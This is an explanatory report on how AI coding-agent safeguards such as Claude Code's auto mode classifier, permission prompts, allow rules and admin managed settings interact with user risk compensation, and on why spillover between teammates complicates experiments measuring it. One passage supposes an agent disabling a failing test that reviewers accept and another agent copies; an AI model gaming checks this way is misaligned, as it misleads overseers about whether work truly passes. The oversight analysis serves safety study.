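# Spillover between users in team and enterprise deployments of AI agents

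## Offsetting, user-level experiments and the no-interference assumption

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent roughly as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Agents can do damage, so the companies that sell them add safeguards, which are product features meant to prevent harmful or irreversible actions. A safeguard can also make users less careful, because someone who expects an automated check to catch a disastrous command has less reason to watch for one. This response is called offsetting, or risk compensation, and it cancels part of the safeguard's benefit.

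To measure offsetting, a company can randomly give the safeguard to some users and not others, then compare the two groups. The comparison relies on one user's assignment not affecting anyone else. This assumption is doubtful for colleagues, who share code, settings and often an administrator, though it is fair for strangers. When one user's assignment affects another user's behaviour or outcomes, the effect is called a spillover, or interference in statistics.

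### Coding agents and their permission prompts

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API, and Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, is unusually well documented. The user types a request, and Claude Code reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or has a question. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 such sessions from about 235,000 people. A typical session had about four of these rounds, and each request led to around 10 actions on average, sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent therefore chooses most of the commands, and users have to look to find out what they are.

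Approval prompts make the user look at what the agent is about to do. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. The prompt shows the command, and the user can approve it once, approve it and skip future prompts for similar commands, or refuse it.

The second of those answers usually saves an allow rule. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, an allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Rules vary widely in breadth. A rule that allows only `npm test` lets a project's test suite run, but a rule that allows any Python command permits nearly anything, since a Python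 program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Rules are stored in settings files, which a team can keep with its code so that every developer works under the same rules.

Users can also turn the prompts off with bypass mode, which skips nearly all other checks too. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. A session in which the agent acts without a person approving each action is an unsupervised session, and bypass mode is the most direct way to get one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex also distinguish one-off approvals from broader ones that last for a session or longer.

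Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the high rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts carefully. They also reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they do push back when the question seems worth their attention. But many users have stopped answering prompts at all, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026 about half of the active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

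*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows some of the harm. It analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve its own actions.

### Auto mode

Auto mode is Anthropic's answer to this and the running example of a safeguard here. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It allows actions that look safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts come back. Read-only actions, ordinary edits in the working folder and commands that match a narrow allow rule skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules because they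 would let commands bypass the classifier.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature in March 2026 as a preview for team customers. In August, Anthropic began making it the default on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions in current versions start in auto mode by default on every plan. The code editor Cursor has a comparable feature, and Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* justifies it on the same grounds, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

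Before the August change, Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode reviewed the same set and stopped 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the reverse happened. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

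The testers' own code was not at risk, so 13.6% may understate how often people catch a command that threatens their own work. The gap between the two reviewers is so wide that this probably doesn't change which did better. The test did not measure how users behave once they have auto mode. Both reviewers faced the same commands, but a real user who trusts the classifier might give the agent larger jobs or access to more systems.

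### Offsetting and the offset share

The idea that people take more risks when they are better protected comes from research on cars. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* credits Lave and Weber with proposing it first, in 1970, but it is named after the economist Sam Peltzman. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) examined the American safety rules of the 1960s and found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules took effect. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that the work began with an estimate of what the death rate would have been without seat belts, and that comparing it with the actual rate showed no benefit. Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside cars offset the rules' effect on deaths inside them. Robertson (1977) disputed this conclusion in *A critical analysis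 of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some offsetting, but far too little to outweigh the engineering benefit. Most later tests have found some as well, so the main question has long been how large the effect is.

The offset share puts a number on this. It is the fraction of a safeguard's expected harm reduction that changed user behaviour cancels:

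offset share = (harm with safeguard and changed behaviour − harm with safeguard and old behaviour) / (harm without safeguard − harm with safeguard and old behaviour)

The offsetting share is the benefit lost because people react to the safeguard, divided by the benefit it would bring if nobody reacted. A share of 0 means no offsetting, and a share of 1 means the whole benefit is lost. Above 1, the safeguard leaves people worse off than before. The share would be negative if the safeguard made users more careful.

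The tester study's figures can illustrate the offset share, with the classifier as the safeguard and each dangerous command that gets through counted as one unit of harm. Without the classifier, the testers let 910 of the 1,053 commands through. With the classifier running, 110 would have got through if the testers had kept reviewing every prompt, and 116 if they had stopped. The offset share is then (116 − 110) / (910 − 110), or less than 1%. It is this small because, on these figures, the testers' reviews would have stopped only six commands that the classifier missed.

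Suppose users who rely on the classifier also delegate riskier jobs, which produce twice as many dangerous commands. Then 232 get through, and the share rises to (232 − 110) / 800, about 15%. For the benefit to vanish, dangerous commands would have to become nearly eight times as common. That seems like a large increase, but the calculation treats all harms as equal, and a user who starts giving an agent access to production systems changes the size of the harms as well as their number. The calculation also assumes that the user was previously reviewing prompts. Someone coming from bypass mode has no prompt review to give up, so offsetting could only come from riskier work or from looser supervision of other kinds.

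### What usage telemetry can and can't settle

Companies already have a lot of data on how people supervise agents. Claude Code automatically records events in each session, and customers can export this telemetry to their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the export includes every permission decision (accept or reject, labeled by source) and every change of permission mode, along with identifiers for the user and the organization.

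In Anthropic's February 2026 study, about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that no action waited for the user. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets both trends as a shift in strategy from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. If that is right, the auto-approval rate alone overstates how much supervision users have given up.

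Auto-approval rose from 20% to 40% as users gained experience. These users were not offsetting in response to the classifier, because the study came out a month before auto mode did. Anthropic suggests that users' trust grew steadily, and notes that part of the rise may be people changing a default that didn't suit them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who reach 750 sessions probably differed from the rest at the start.

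Supervision was already loosening, so anyone who measures offsetting by comparing users before and after a safeguard arrives would wrongly attribute all of the loosening to the safeguard.

Comparing people who chose auto mode with people who didn't has a similar weakness, because the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures include the effect of any habits auto mode users had developed, which the tester study could not measure.

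### User-level experiments

A randomized experiment removes users' choice of mode. The company might take 10,000 users and randomly select which ones get auto mode (the treatment group) and which stay in Manual mode (the control group). After some weeks, it compares the groups on an outcome such as harmful actions per user. To detect changed behaviour, it also needs outcomes such as the size of the tasks people delegate or how often they interrupt the agent. The share of unsupervised sessions can't show this, because every session in auto mode is unsupervised by design.

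Statisticians describe the logic in terms of potential outcomes. Each user has one potential outcome with the safeguard and another without it, and the difference is the safeguard's effect on that user. Nobody can observe this effect, because each user experiences only one of the two outcomes. Random assignment still lets researchers estimate the average effect, because it makes the groups alike apart from chance. The control group's average can therefore stand in for what the treated users' average would have been without the safeguard.

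Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only two of the three quantities in the offset share. Control users provide the level of harm without the safeguard, and treated users provide the level with the safeguard and changed behaviour. The third quantity is the level of harm with the safeguard and the old behaviour, a combination that nobody in either group has. The company has to get that number some other way, for example by running the classifier silently on control users' sessions and logging what it would have blocked. Control users therefore provide both the starting level of harm and the evidence of how people behave without the safeguard.

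### The no-interference assumption

Giving each user two potential outcomes assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which treatments other users receive. Otherwise, "what would happen to Ben without the safeguard" has no definite answer. The statistician David Cox stated this condition in 1958, and in 1980 Donald Rubin made it part of what is now known as the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. SUTVA also assumes that the treatment comes in only one version. That is already a little doubtful for auto mode, since administrators can add their own rules to what the classifier blocks.

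Two users are enough to violate the no-interference assumption. Suppose Ana and Ben work on the same repository, the shared store of code that their team's tools keep in sync. The experiment puts Ana in auto mode and leaves Ben in Manual mode. Because a classifier reviews her commands, Ana stops worrying about each one and adds a line to the repository's shared settings file that allows any Python command. The line has no effect in Ana's sessions, because auto mode ignores rules that broad and the classifier keeps reviewing. Ben then downloads the latest version of the repository, including the settings file. Manual mode applies the rule as written, so Python commands now run on his machine without a prompt or classifier review.

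(The file couldn't have switched Ben into auto mode or bypass mode. Claude Code ignores both of those settings when they come from a repository. Allow rules do travel.)

Suppose Ben's agent takes 7 harmful actions in a month when Ana is in the treatment group, but would have taken 4 if she had also been in the control group. Ben never received auto mode, so both numbers are his outcome "without the safeguard". Two users can be assigned in four ways, and each user can have a different outcome under each. The no-interference assumption reduces each user's four possible outcomes to two, which ignores the difference between 4 and 7. Ben's behavior also no longer shows how people act when no safeguard is around, which the control group was meant to measure. Statisticians call this contamination, and it biases the estimated offset share.

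Spillover can affect Ben even if his behaviour doesn't change. If Ana delegates a bolder task and the agent wipes a test database they both use, this harms Ben directly. An administrator who sees Ana's good results can also cause spillover by putting both users in auto mode through managed settings, which override the users' own.

Random assignment makes Ana and Ben comparable at the start but doesn't prevent one from affecting the other afterwards. The telemetry doesn't reveal much either. When Ben's Python commands run, the exported log gives the source of each decision as "config". Claude Code uses this label for a user's own rules, a repository's shared rules, an administrator's policy and the permission mode itself, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the event doesn't indicate which of them applied. An analyst would see that Ben, a control user, had stopped answering prompts,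 and could easily assume this was his own decision.

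## Admin policies and mandates

Ben's prompts might have stopped because of Ana's line in the shared settings file, but an administrator could also have turned them off for the whole company, which Claude Code allows through managed settings. In that case, neither Ana nor Ben made the decision.

If an admin changes a policy because of what treated users do, the change is a spillover, and it can affect every user at once. A policy that predates the experiment isn't a spillover, because it doesn't depend on anyone's assignment. It can still ruin the measurement by blocking the safeguard for users assigned to receive it or by forbidding the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

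### How an admin's setting reaches a user's agent

On a Team or Enterprise plan, an account owner can enter a policy, such as a company-wide ban on bypass mode, in the admin console on Anthropic's website. According to Anthropic's documentation on server-managed settings, each developer's copy of Claude Code downloads the policy at startup and checks for changes every hour. Most changes take effect in sessions that are already running.

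The company can also put the policy on its machines. Its device-management system can install a macOS configuration profile or a Windows registry entry, or an admin can place a `managed-settings.json` file in a system folder. According to Anthropic's page on managed settings, server and device policies cover different sessions. A session on Anthropic's cloud machines can't read a policy stored on a laptop, so it needs the server policy. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work beyond coding, never downloads the console's policy, so on a laptop it needs the device policy. A policy delivered by only one route can therefore apply to a developer's terminal session but not to their cloud or Cowork session.

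If a company uses several routes, Claude Code ranks them: server first, then device management, then the file. By default it takes the highest-ranked policy that contains any setting at all and ignores nearly everything in the others. An admin who adds one unrelated setting in the console can thereby switch off most of a policy file that the company deployed earlier. (Admins can ask Claude Code to merge the policies instead.)

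The managed policy overrides the developer's own settings, the repository's shared settings and settings passed on the command line, except in a few cases where a stricter value from a lower level applies. But according to Anthropic's guide for admins, Claude Code adds the developer's allow and deny rules to the admin's. Developers can extend those lists but can't remove anything from them, so an admin who allows three commands has not limited developers to those three.

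A policy may also fail to take effect as the admin intended. On a machine with no saved copy, a session can start before the policy arrives, and if the download fails, the session normally continues without it. Admins can prevent this by making Claude Code refuse to start without a freshly downloaded policy. A developer with administrator rights on their own machine can edit a policy stored there. Recent versions of Claude Code treat an unreadable value for the default mode as Manual, so a typo could take a whole company out of auto mode.

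### Defaults and locks

Some managed settings change only where a developer starts, while others remove an option. The table shows the four that matter most here.

| Managed setting | What it does | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `defaultMode` | Sets the mode in which new sessions start | Switch to any available mode |
| `disableAutoMode` | Removes auto mode | Use Manual mode, or bypass mode if the admin permits it |
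| `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Removes bypass mode | Use auto mode, or write broad allow rules for Manual mode |
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from developers and repositories | Approve actions one at a time, or change mode |

A managed default is quite weak. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, people in an organization with a managed default can still switch to auto mode, and in the terminal this takes a keystroke or two. Many of Manual mode's prompts for shell commands include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", according to Anthropic's documentation on permissions. A company that wants to keep its developers out of auto mode therefore needs `disableAutoMode`, not just a Manual default.

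Below, a setting is imposed if the developer can't change it and chosen if they could have. Defaults they could have changed count as chosen, which is a bit generous, since many people never look at them. The distinction matters because offsetting is a change in what people choose to do.

The lock on permission rules would also have protected Ben. His copy of Claude Code would have ignored Ana's line about Python because that line came from the repository. An admin policy can therefore block one channel of spillover, and an experiment in companies that lock many settings would find less of this contamination than one run elsewhere.

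People in the same company can be under different policies. An admin can deploy different files or profiles to different groups of machines, and on Enterprise plans can now use the console to give each group its own configuration. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, the console couldn't yet target a group. Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans* describes groups as collections of members, for example by team or department. Policies set for such groups also vary with the kind of work people do, so a company's infrastructure team might have locks that its web designers don't. An analyst who records only one policy per organization would miss these differences.

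OpenAI's Codex has an admin-enforced file called `requirements.toml`, which is the counterpart to Claude Code's managed settings. PromptArmor, a security vendor, has a tool called *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* that generates policies for both products. The problems below are therefore unlikely to be limited to one vendor, although the exact locks and their precedence will differ.

### Policies that override the assigned treatment

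The simplest way to run an experiment on auto mode is to change the built-in default for randomly chosen users. But Claude Code uses the built-in default only if neither the command line nor a settings file sets a mode. An admin's default therefore overrides the one the experiment assigns.

According to Anthropic's August announcement, Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If an experiment assigned 275 of them to Manual mode through the built-in default, their sessions would still start in auto mode. Unless some of them switched to Manual mode themselves, the company would have no control group.

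Overrides in the other direction distort the offset share more. Suppose each user in Manual mode causes 10 harmful actions per month. With the classifier, each would cause 2 if their habits stayed the same, but they become more relaxed and cause 4. The true offset share is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 25%.

Suppose 30% of users work at companies that have disabled auto mode. Assigning these users to treatment has no effect, so they still cause 10 harmful actions each. The treatment group's average is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. Running the classifier silently on control users' sessions still gives an average of 2 harmful actions under the old habits. The estimated offset share is therefore (5.8 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 47.5%. Users behave just as they did in the previous example, but the estimate has nearly doubled because it counts harm in sessions where the classifier never ran as harm from people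 relying on the classifier.

Companies that mandate auto mode are less of a problem for the offset share. Their control users cause 4 harmful actions, the same as their treated users, and the classifier's logs show the same 4 getting through. These users add nothing to the numerator or denominator, so the share stays at 25%. They still make the safeguard look less useful overall, because treated and control users at these companies both have it.

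An analyst can avoid both errors by dropping every user, treated or control, whose organization had fixed the mode before the experiment began. Random assignment couldn't have affected those policies, so the remaining groups are still comparable. Dropping only the treated users who are in Manual mode would be a mistake, because some of them chose it. According to Anthropic's changelog, the telemetry that customers can export has recorded the permission mode with each permission decision since October. The mode alone doesn't show whether the user or the organization chose it. The resulting estimate only describes organizations that let users choose, which may well be the less cautious ones.

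An admin's data settings can unintentionally remove an organization from an experiment. When an admin turns off the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, Claude Code also stops fetching feature flags, which vendors use to turn features on remotely for particular users. Until late September, sessions without feature flags started in Manual mode on every plan. Developers in these organizations therefore did not receive the treatment and did not appear in Anthropic's usage data. They are hardly a random sample, since their admins had objected to sending data.

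### When zero means "not allowed"

An experiment might look for offsetting in the permission rules people write. If a safeguard makes people relax, treated users should add more broad allow rules than control users, as Ana did. But in an organization that ignores developers' rules, neither group has any reason to write them, so the measured effect is zero even if every treated user wants to allow everything.

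When an admin policy locks some users' permission settings, the average effect across all users understates how much the others offset a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard increases the share of users with broad allow rules by 10 percentage points among those free to adopt them, and the policy prevents half of all users from doing so. The average increase would be 5 points, and a reader could wrongly conclude that people are only mildly inclined to offset the safeguard.

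If a company keeps its locks, zero correctly forecasts how many broad rules its developers will be running. But zero is no evidence of what people would do without the locks, which matters to a vendor deciding whether to ship the safeguard to everyone, or to an admin thinking of removing the lock because "people here don't misuse it".

Developers can also offset the effect of locks in many other ways. No permission setting controls how carefully they read the agent's finished code, how large a job they hand over or how often they interrupt. Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code. As Anthropic points out, they don't cover a developer who calls the same models through another tool. If developers move riskier work to other tools because of the locks, Claude Code's telemetry would show less risk than before. An experiment in a locked organization should therefore measure task size and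 interruptions, and ideally which other tools people use.

Locks also change which mode developers start from. Users who switch to auto mode from bypass mode have no prompt review to give up. If a company forbids bypass mode, its developers switch from Manual mode instead and have some prompt-reading left to lose. The strictest companies could therefore show the most offsetting on this measure, more because of where their developers started than because of how careful they are.

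### Organizations that offset

Admins can also offset a safeguard by taking more risk elsewhere. A company that trusts the classifier might drop other precautions, give agents access to more systems, or stop requiring approval for certain commands. An admin's decision to relax affects everyone under the policy, while a user's mostly affects that user's own sessions.

Garner Health's change has some features of offsetting. The company made auto mode the default and moved to a standard development process that, in Anthropic's description, "no longer depends on hand-curated command allowlists", so it replaced one precaution with another. That isn't necessarily offsetting, because an allowlist leaves every other command to a person, and people did far worse than the classifier in the tester study. It would be offsetting if Garner Health also gave its agents riskier work because of the classifier,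 but the announcement includes no information on that.

Nuro, another customer in the same announcement, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight. This seems closer to what the offsetting hypothesis predicts, since the company is delegating long tasks while nobody is watching. Gusto, by contrast, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, and auto mode increases supervision for someone who would otherwise have had no checks. A vendor selected all of these success stories, and they don't include harm rates from before and after adoption, so they can show that organizations respond but not how much harm results.

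According to the announcement, among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). If auto mode caused all of that increase and dangerous commands rose in proportion, the tester study's 116 commands that get past the classifier alone would become 145, and the offset share would be (145 − 110) / 800, or about 4%. Greater volume alone therefore wouldn't cancel much of the benefit. And much of the 25% may come from productive teams adopting new features sooner.

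A user-level experiment can't easily detect the organization's response, because the response affects both groups. In the earlier example, each control user caused 10 harmful actions and each treated user caused 4. If the admin notices that incidents are down and gives everyone's agents access to another system, this might add 2 harmful actions per user that the classifier doesn't catch. Control users would then cause 12 each and treated users 6. The difference is still 6, and since the silently run classifier now lets 4 through, the experiment still gives an offset share of (6 − 4) / (12 − 4), or 25%. But without the safeguard, the admin would have left access alone and each user would have caused 10. The safeguard therefore reduced harmful actions by only 4 per treated user, from 10 to 6, and the offset share that includes the admin's decision is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 50%.

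The admin's response can also make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose the admin instead adds a managed rule that allows any Python command. Like Ana's rule, this has no effect in auto mode, so treated users stay at 4 harmful actions each while control users go from 10 to 13. The estimated effect is then 9 harmful actions prevented per user, but giving the safeguard to everyone would prevent only 6.

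Admins may also tighten rules. Developers are less likely to object to a ban on bypass mode once they have auto mode as a convenient alternative. An admin who doesn't trust the classifier could add rules about what it must never approve, or require a prompt before every push to a shared repository. If the safeguard makes admins more cautious in these ways, the organization's contribution to the offset share is negative. On the evidence so far, I expect both reactions to occur in different companies, but there is no good basis yet for guessing which is more common.

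### The plan-by-plan rollout of auto mode

Auto mode reached different customers at different times, which seems to offer a way to measure spillover without running an experiment. It launched in preview on the Team plan on March 24, 2026, with Enterprise due to follow within days. A Team administrator then had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic made it generally available on July 10.

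On August 14, auto mode became the built-in default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already set another default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. Defaults set by Team admins also stayed in place. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in. Anthropic said it was "giving admins time to review the change" and planned to extend the default to these customers the following month.

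According to Anthropic's changelog, the company extended the default on September 25 to interactive sessions that ran through outside cloud providers or had telemetry turned off, and on September 28 to every plan and provider. For some customers, scripted runs, which have no user present to answer a prompt, also briefly used this default before returning to Manual mode in October. In organizations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode.

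According to an October 22 update, auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps other than Claude Code the following week on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise admins would get an email before their organizations followed. Anthropic's *Release notes*, which run to November 12, mention neither that rollout nor a date for Enterprise. When the update appeared, auto mode had already been the default in Claude Code on Enterprise plans for over three weeks.

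If a Team admin never touched the setting, the company's developers had no auto mode in March but started in it by the end of August. The company didn't decide to trust the classifier, so its switch shouldn't count as organization-level offsetting.

For about six weeks, from August 14 to September 28, Team sessions started in auto mode by default and Enterprise sessions in Manual mode. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the default, because customers choose their own plan for reasons related to supervision. Enterprise plans offer finer control over what each group of employees may do, and they are the plans with the HIPAA configuration. Organization size distinguishes the two groups less reliably than it used to, because any organization has been able to buy an Enterprise plan online since February. Still, a company that pays for extra controls probably supervises its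 agents differently from one that doesn't.

The plans also differed in how they treated the extra computation that the classifier needs. On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for it, but it still counted towards usage on Enterprise plans. Both groups were also mixed, because Team admins could keep Manual mode and Enterprise admins could adopt auto mode early. The Enterprise users who had auto mode were therefore disproportionately those whose admins wanted it.

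A common remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. If Enterprise developers always write fewer allow rules, subtracting each plan's earlier figure removes that difference. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both plans would have changed by the same amount if the default had not changed. That assumption is doubtful here because, in June, the share of command-line users with an allow rule for shell commands was already growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. If Team users continued at that rate and Enterprise users, with more locks, grew half as fast, a gap of about 3 points would open over the six weeks even without any offsetting.

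Comparing Enterprise before and after its own switch doesn't help much either, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the switch, September 28, and Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. If Enterprise developers gave their agents larger jobs in October, they may have been responding to the new default or to better models. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by randomly choosing which Enterprise organizations got the default first.

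## Copying and influence between teammates

An administrator can change everyone's settings at once, but developers can also change how their colleagues supervise agents, sometimes without meaning to. Ana did this by adding one line to a shared file. She could also have influenced Ben by sending him her rules, writing a helper agent that he started using, or leaving her own agent running over lunch where he could see it.

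### Settings in a shared repository

Claude Code reads a project's shared settings from `.claude/settings.json`. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most changes, including new permission rules, to sessions that are already running.

According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, a repository's allow rules take effect only after the user accepts a trust dialog that lists them. But Claude Code stores the answer for the whole repository, so if Ben accepted the dialog on his first day, he presumably wouldn't see it again when Ana's line arrived months later.

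Most allow rules probably never reach a colleague this way. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule in a separate file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, and configures git to leave that file out of the repository.

The shared file can also change the mode in which a colleague's sessions start, with some odd results:

| What one developer commits | What happens in a teammate's terminal sessions |
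| --- | --- |
| An allow rule | It applies once the teammate has trusted the repository |
| A deny or ask rule | It applies without the trust step, since it only restricts the agent |
| Manual mode as the default | It overrides the teammate's personal default |
| Auto mode as the default | Claude Code ignores the value, but uses the built-in default instead of the teammate's personal one |
| Bypass mode as the default | Claude Code ignores the value and starts in Manual mode |
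| Extra rules for the auto mode classifier | Nothing |

The rows on starting modes come from Anthropic's page on permission modes. Under the rules they list, a control user can contaminate the treatment group. If Ben commits Manual mode as the project's default, Ana's sessions in that repository start in Manual mode, even though the experiment assigned her to auto mode. She can switch back with a keystroke, but she may not bother.

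The row on auto mode matters more outside an experiment. The experiment set Ben's built-in default to Manual, so a line requesting auto mode would leave him in Manual. For most developers, the built-in default is now auto mode. If a colleague committed the same line, someone who had chosen Manual in their personal settings would start in auto mode, even though Claude Code technically ignores the line.

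Other products limit this channel in different ways. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a similar trust step for Codex, which loads a repository's configuration file, hooks and rules only if the user trusts the project. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, choosing "Always Allow" for a terminal command in a Copilot session in VS Code updates the user's own settings, and the editor doesn't copy a project's workspace settings to the local program that hosts the agent. An experiment on the same kind of safeguard could therefore find more contamination in one product than in another.

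### Rules, skills and hooks that people pass on

Developers can also copy a colleague's rules by hand, for example from a chat message or an onboarding page. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers keep their agent settings in repositories made for storing configuration. This makes the settings easy to copy. If Ben pastes Ana's Python rule into his personal settings, it applies in all of his projects, so it reaches further than the line in the shared file did.

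Hand copying is also harder to detect, because no commit connects Ana to Ben. An analyst who had the text of everyone's rules could look for teammates with the same unusual rule. A shared common rule would be weak evidence of copying, because Claude Code writes the rule when someone answers "don't ask again", so two people who both approve `npm test` can end up with identical rules independently.

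Auto mode may give colleagues more rules to copy or fewer. Ana may stop caring how broad her rules are, because the classifier reviews her commands anyway. But she sees few prompts in auto mode, so she has fewer occasions to save a rule.

Besides permission rules, teams can share agent instructions through a repository, including a `CLAUDE.md` file, skills (stored instructions for a particular kind of task) and subagents (helper agents with their own instructions and tools). When Ben uses a deployment helper that Ana wrote, he adopts her choices about what the helper should attempt, probably without thinking of this as a decision about supervision.

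Instructions of this kind change what the agent tries to do but not what Claude Code permits. If Ana writes "run database migrations without asking" in `CLAUDE.md`, Ben's agent will probably try to run migrations, but Manual mode will still show him a prompt. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, can also affect approval. A hook that runs before each action can approve it on the user's behalf. A team that shares such a hook can stop seeing some prompts even if nobody has written an allow rule, although deny and ask rules still apply.

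Agents might also pick up habits from one another, even if, like Ana's and Ben's, they usually interact only through the code they leave behind. If Ana's agent disables a failing test and her reviewers accept the change, Ben's agent could find that example in the repository and follow it. In auto mode the classifier reviews messages between agents, but Ana's agent wouldn't need to send one. Ben's own behaviour wouldn't have changed, so this isn't offsetting as defined here, but a user-level experiment would still count the resulting harm in the control group.

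### Following colleagues and managers

Ben may also change his habits because of what he sees other people do. The closest evidence is *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), which studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the company's rollout of Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Its analysis of who adopts covers only Copilot CLI, between January 5 and April 29, 2026. It excludes engineers who had ever had access to Claude Code or had already tried Copilot CLI, so that everyone remaining faced roughly the same choice.

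For each week, they estimated how likely an engineer who had never opened the tool was to open it. Statisticians call this a discrete-time hazard model:

log odds of first use this week = week effect + division effect + β × background + δ × colleagues' recent use

Each engineer leaves the data after their first use. The week effect accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a holiday, and the division effect accounts for lasting differences between large parts of the company. Background covers seniority, years at Microsoft, earlier pull requests and earlier use of Copilot in code editors. Colleagues' recent use means use in the previous 14 days.

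All three measures of colleagues' use predicted whether an engineer would try Copilot CLI. The odds were 54% higher when at least a quarter of the engineer's review partners (people with whom the engineer had exchanged three or more code reviews) had used it than when none had. In the same comparison for colleagues under the same skip-level manager (the manager's manager), the odds were 216% higher. They were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager had used the tool.

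These are changes in odds, not in probability. If 2% of engineers with no exposed colleagues tried the tool in a given week, odds 216% higher would mean about 6% tried it. If the starting figure were 20%, the same increase in odds would mean about 44%.

The associations with continued use were weaker. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted adopters as retained if they were active on at least 5 of the first 14 days. The odds of retention were 66% higher at the top level of skip-level exposure and 22% higher if the manager used the tool.

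The skip-level group predicted adoption much better than review partners did, which is a little surprising because review partners regularly look at each other's work, so direct imitation should be strongest among them. People under the same skip-level manager may barely know each other, but they often share a budget, a product and a leader who might be promoting the tool. The division effects are too broad to control for those similarities. The result therefore fits a local push from management at least as well as it fits engineers copying one another. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention that managers' use could reflect explicit or implicit directives.

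An earlier experiment found much weaker signs of influence between coworkers. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers in 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms randomly gave about half of these workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, meetings and documents. Among those who received it, which firm they worked for alone explained 25.6% of the variation in how many weeks they used it. Workers' earlier habits explained 11.8%, and adding the share of close coworkers with access raised that only to 11.9%.

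The estimated effect of coworkers' access on use was small. Within a firm, going from no coworkers with access to the median of 11.9% predicted an increase of 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks with use, which averaged 41%. Coworkers' access also explained little of the variation in use, but that alone doesn't show the effect was small, because most workers had few colleagues with licences and a factor that hardly varies can't explain much.

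Dillon and colleagues also checked whether Copilot changed people's work more when more of their coworkers had it. Access cut weekly email time by 1.43 hours among workers with an above-median share of coworkers with Copilot, and by 1.16 hours among the rest. Neither this difference nor those on other outcomes were statistically significant. The test was weak because even in the teams with above-median access, only 37% of close coworkers had a licence on average.

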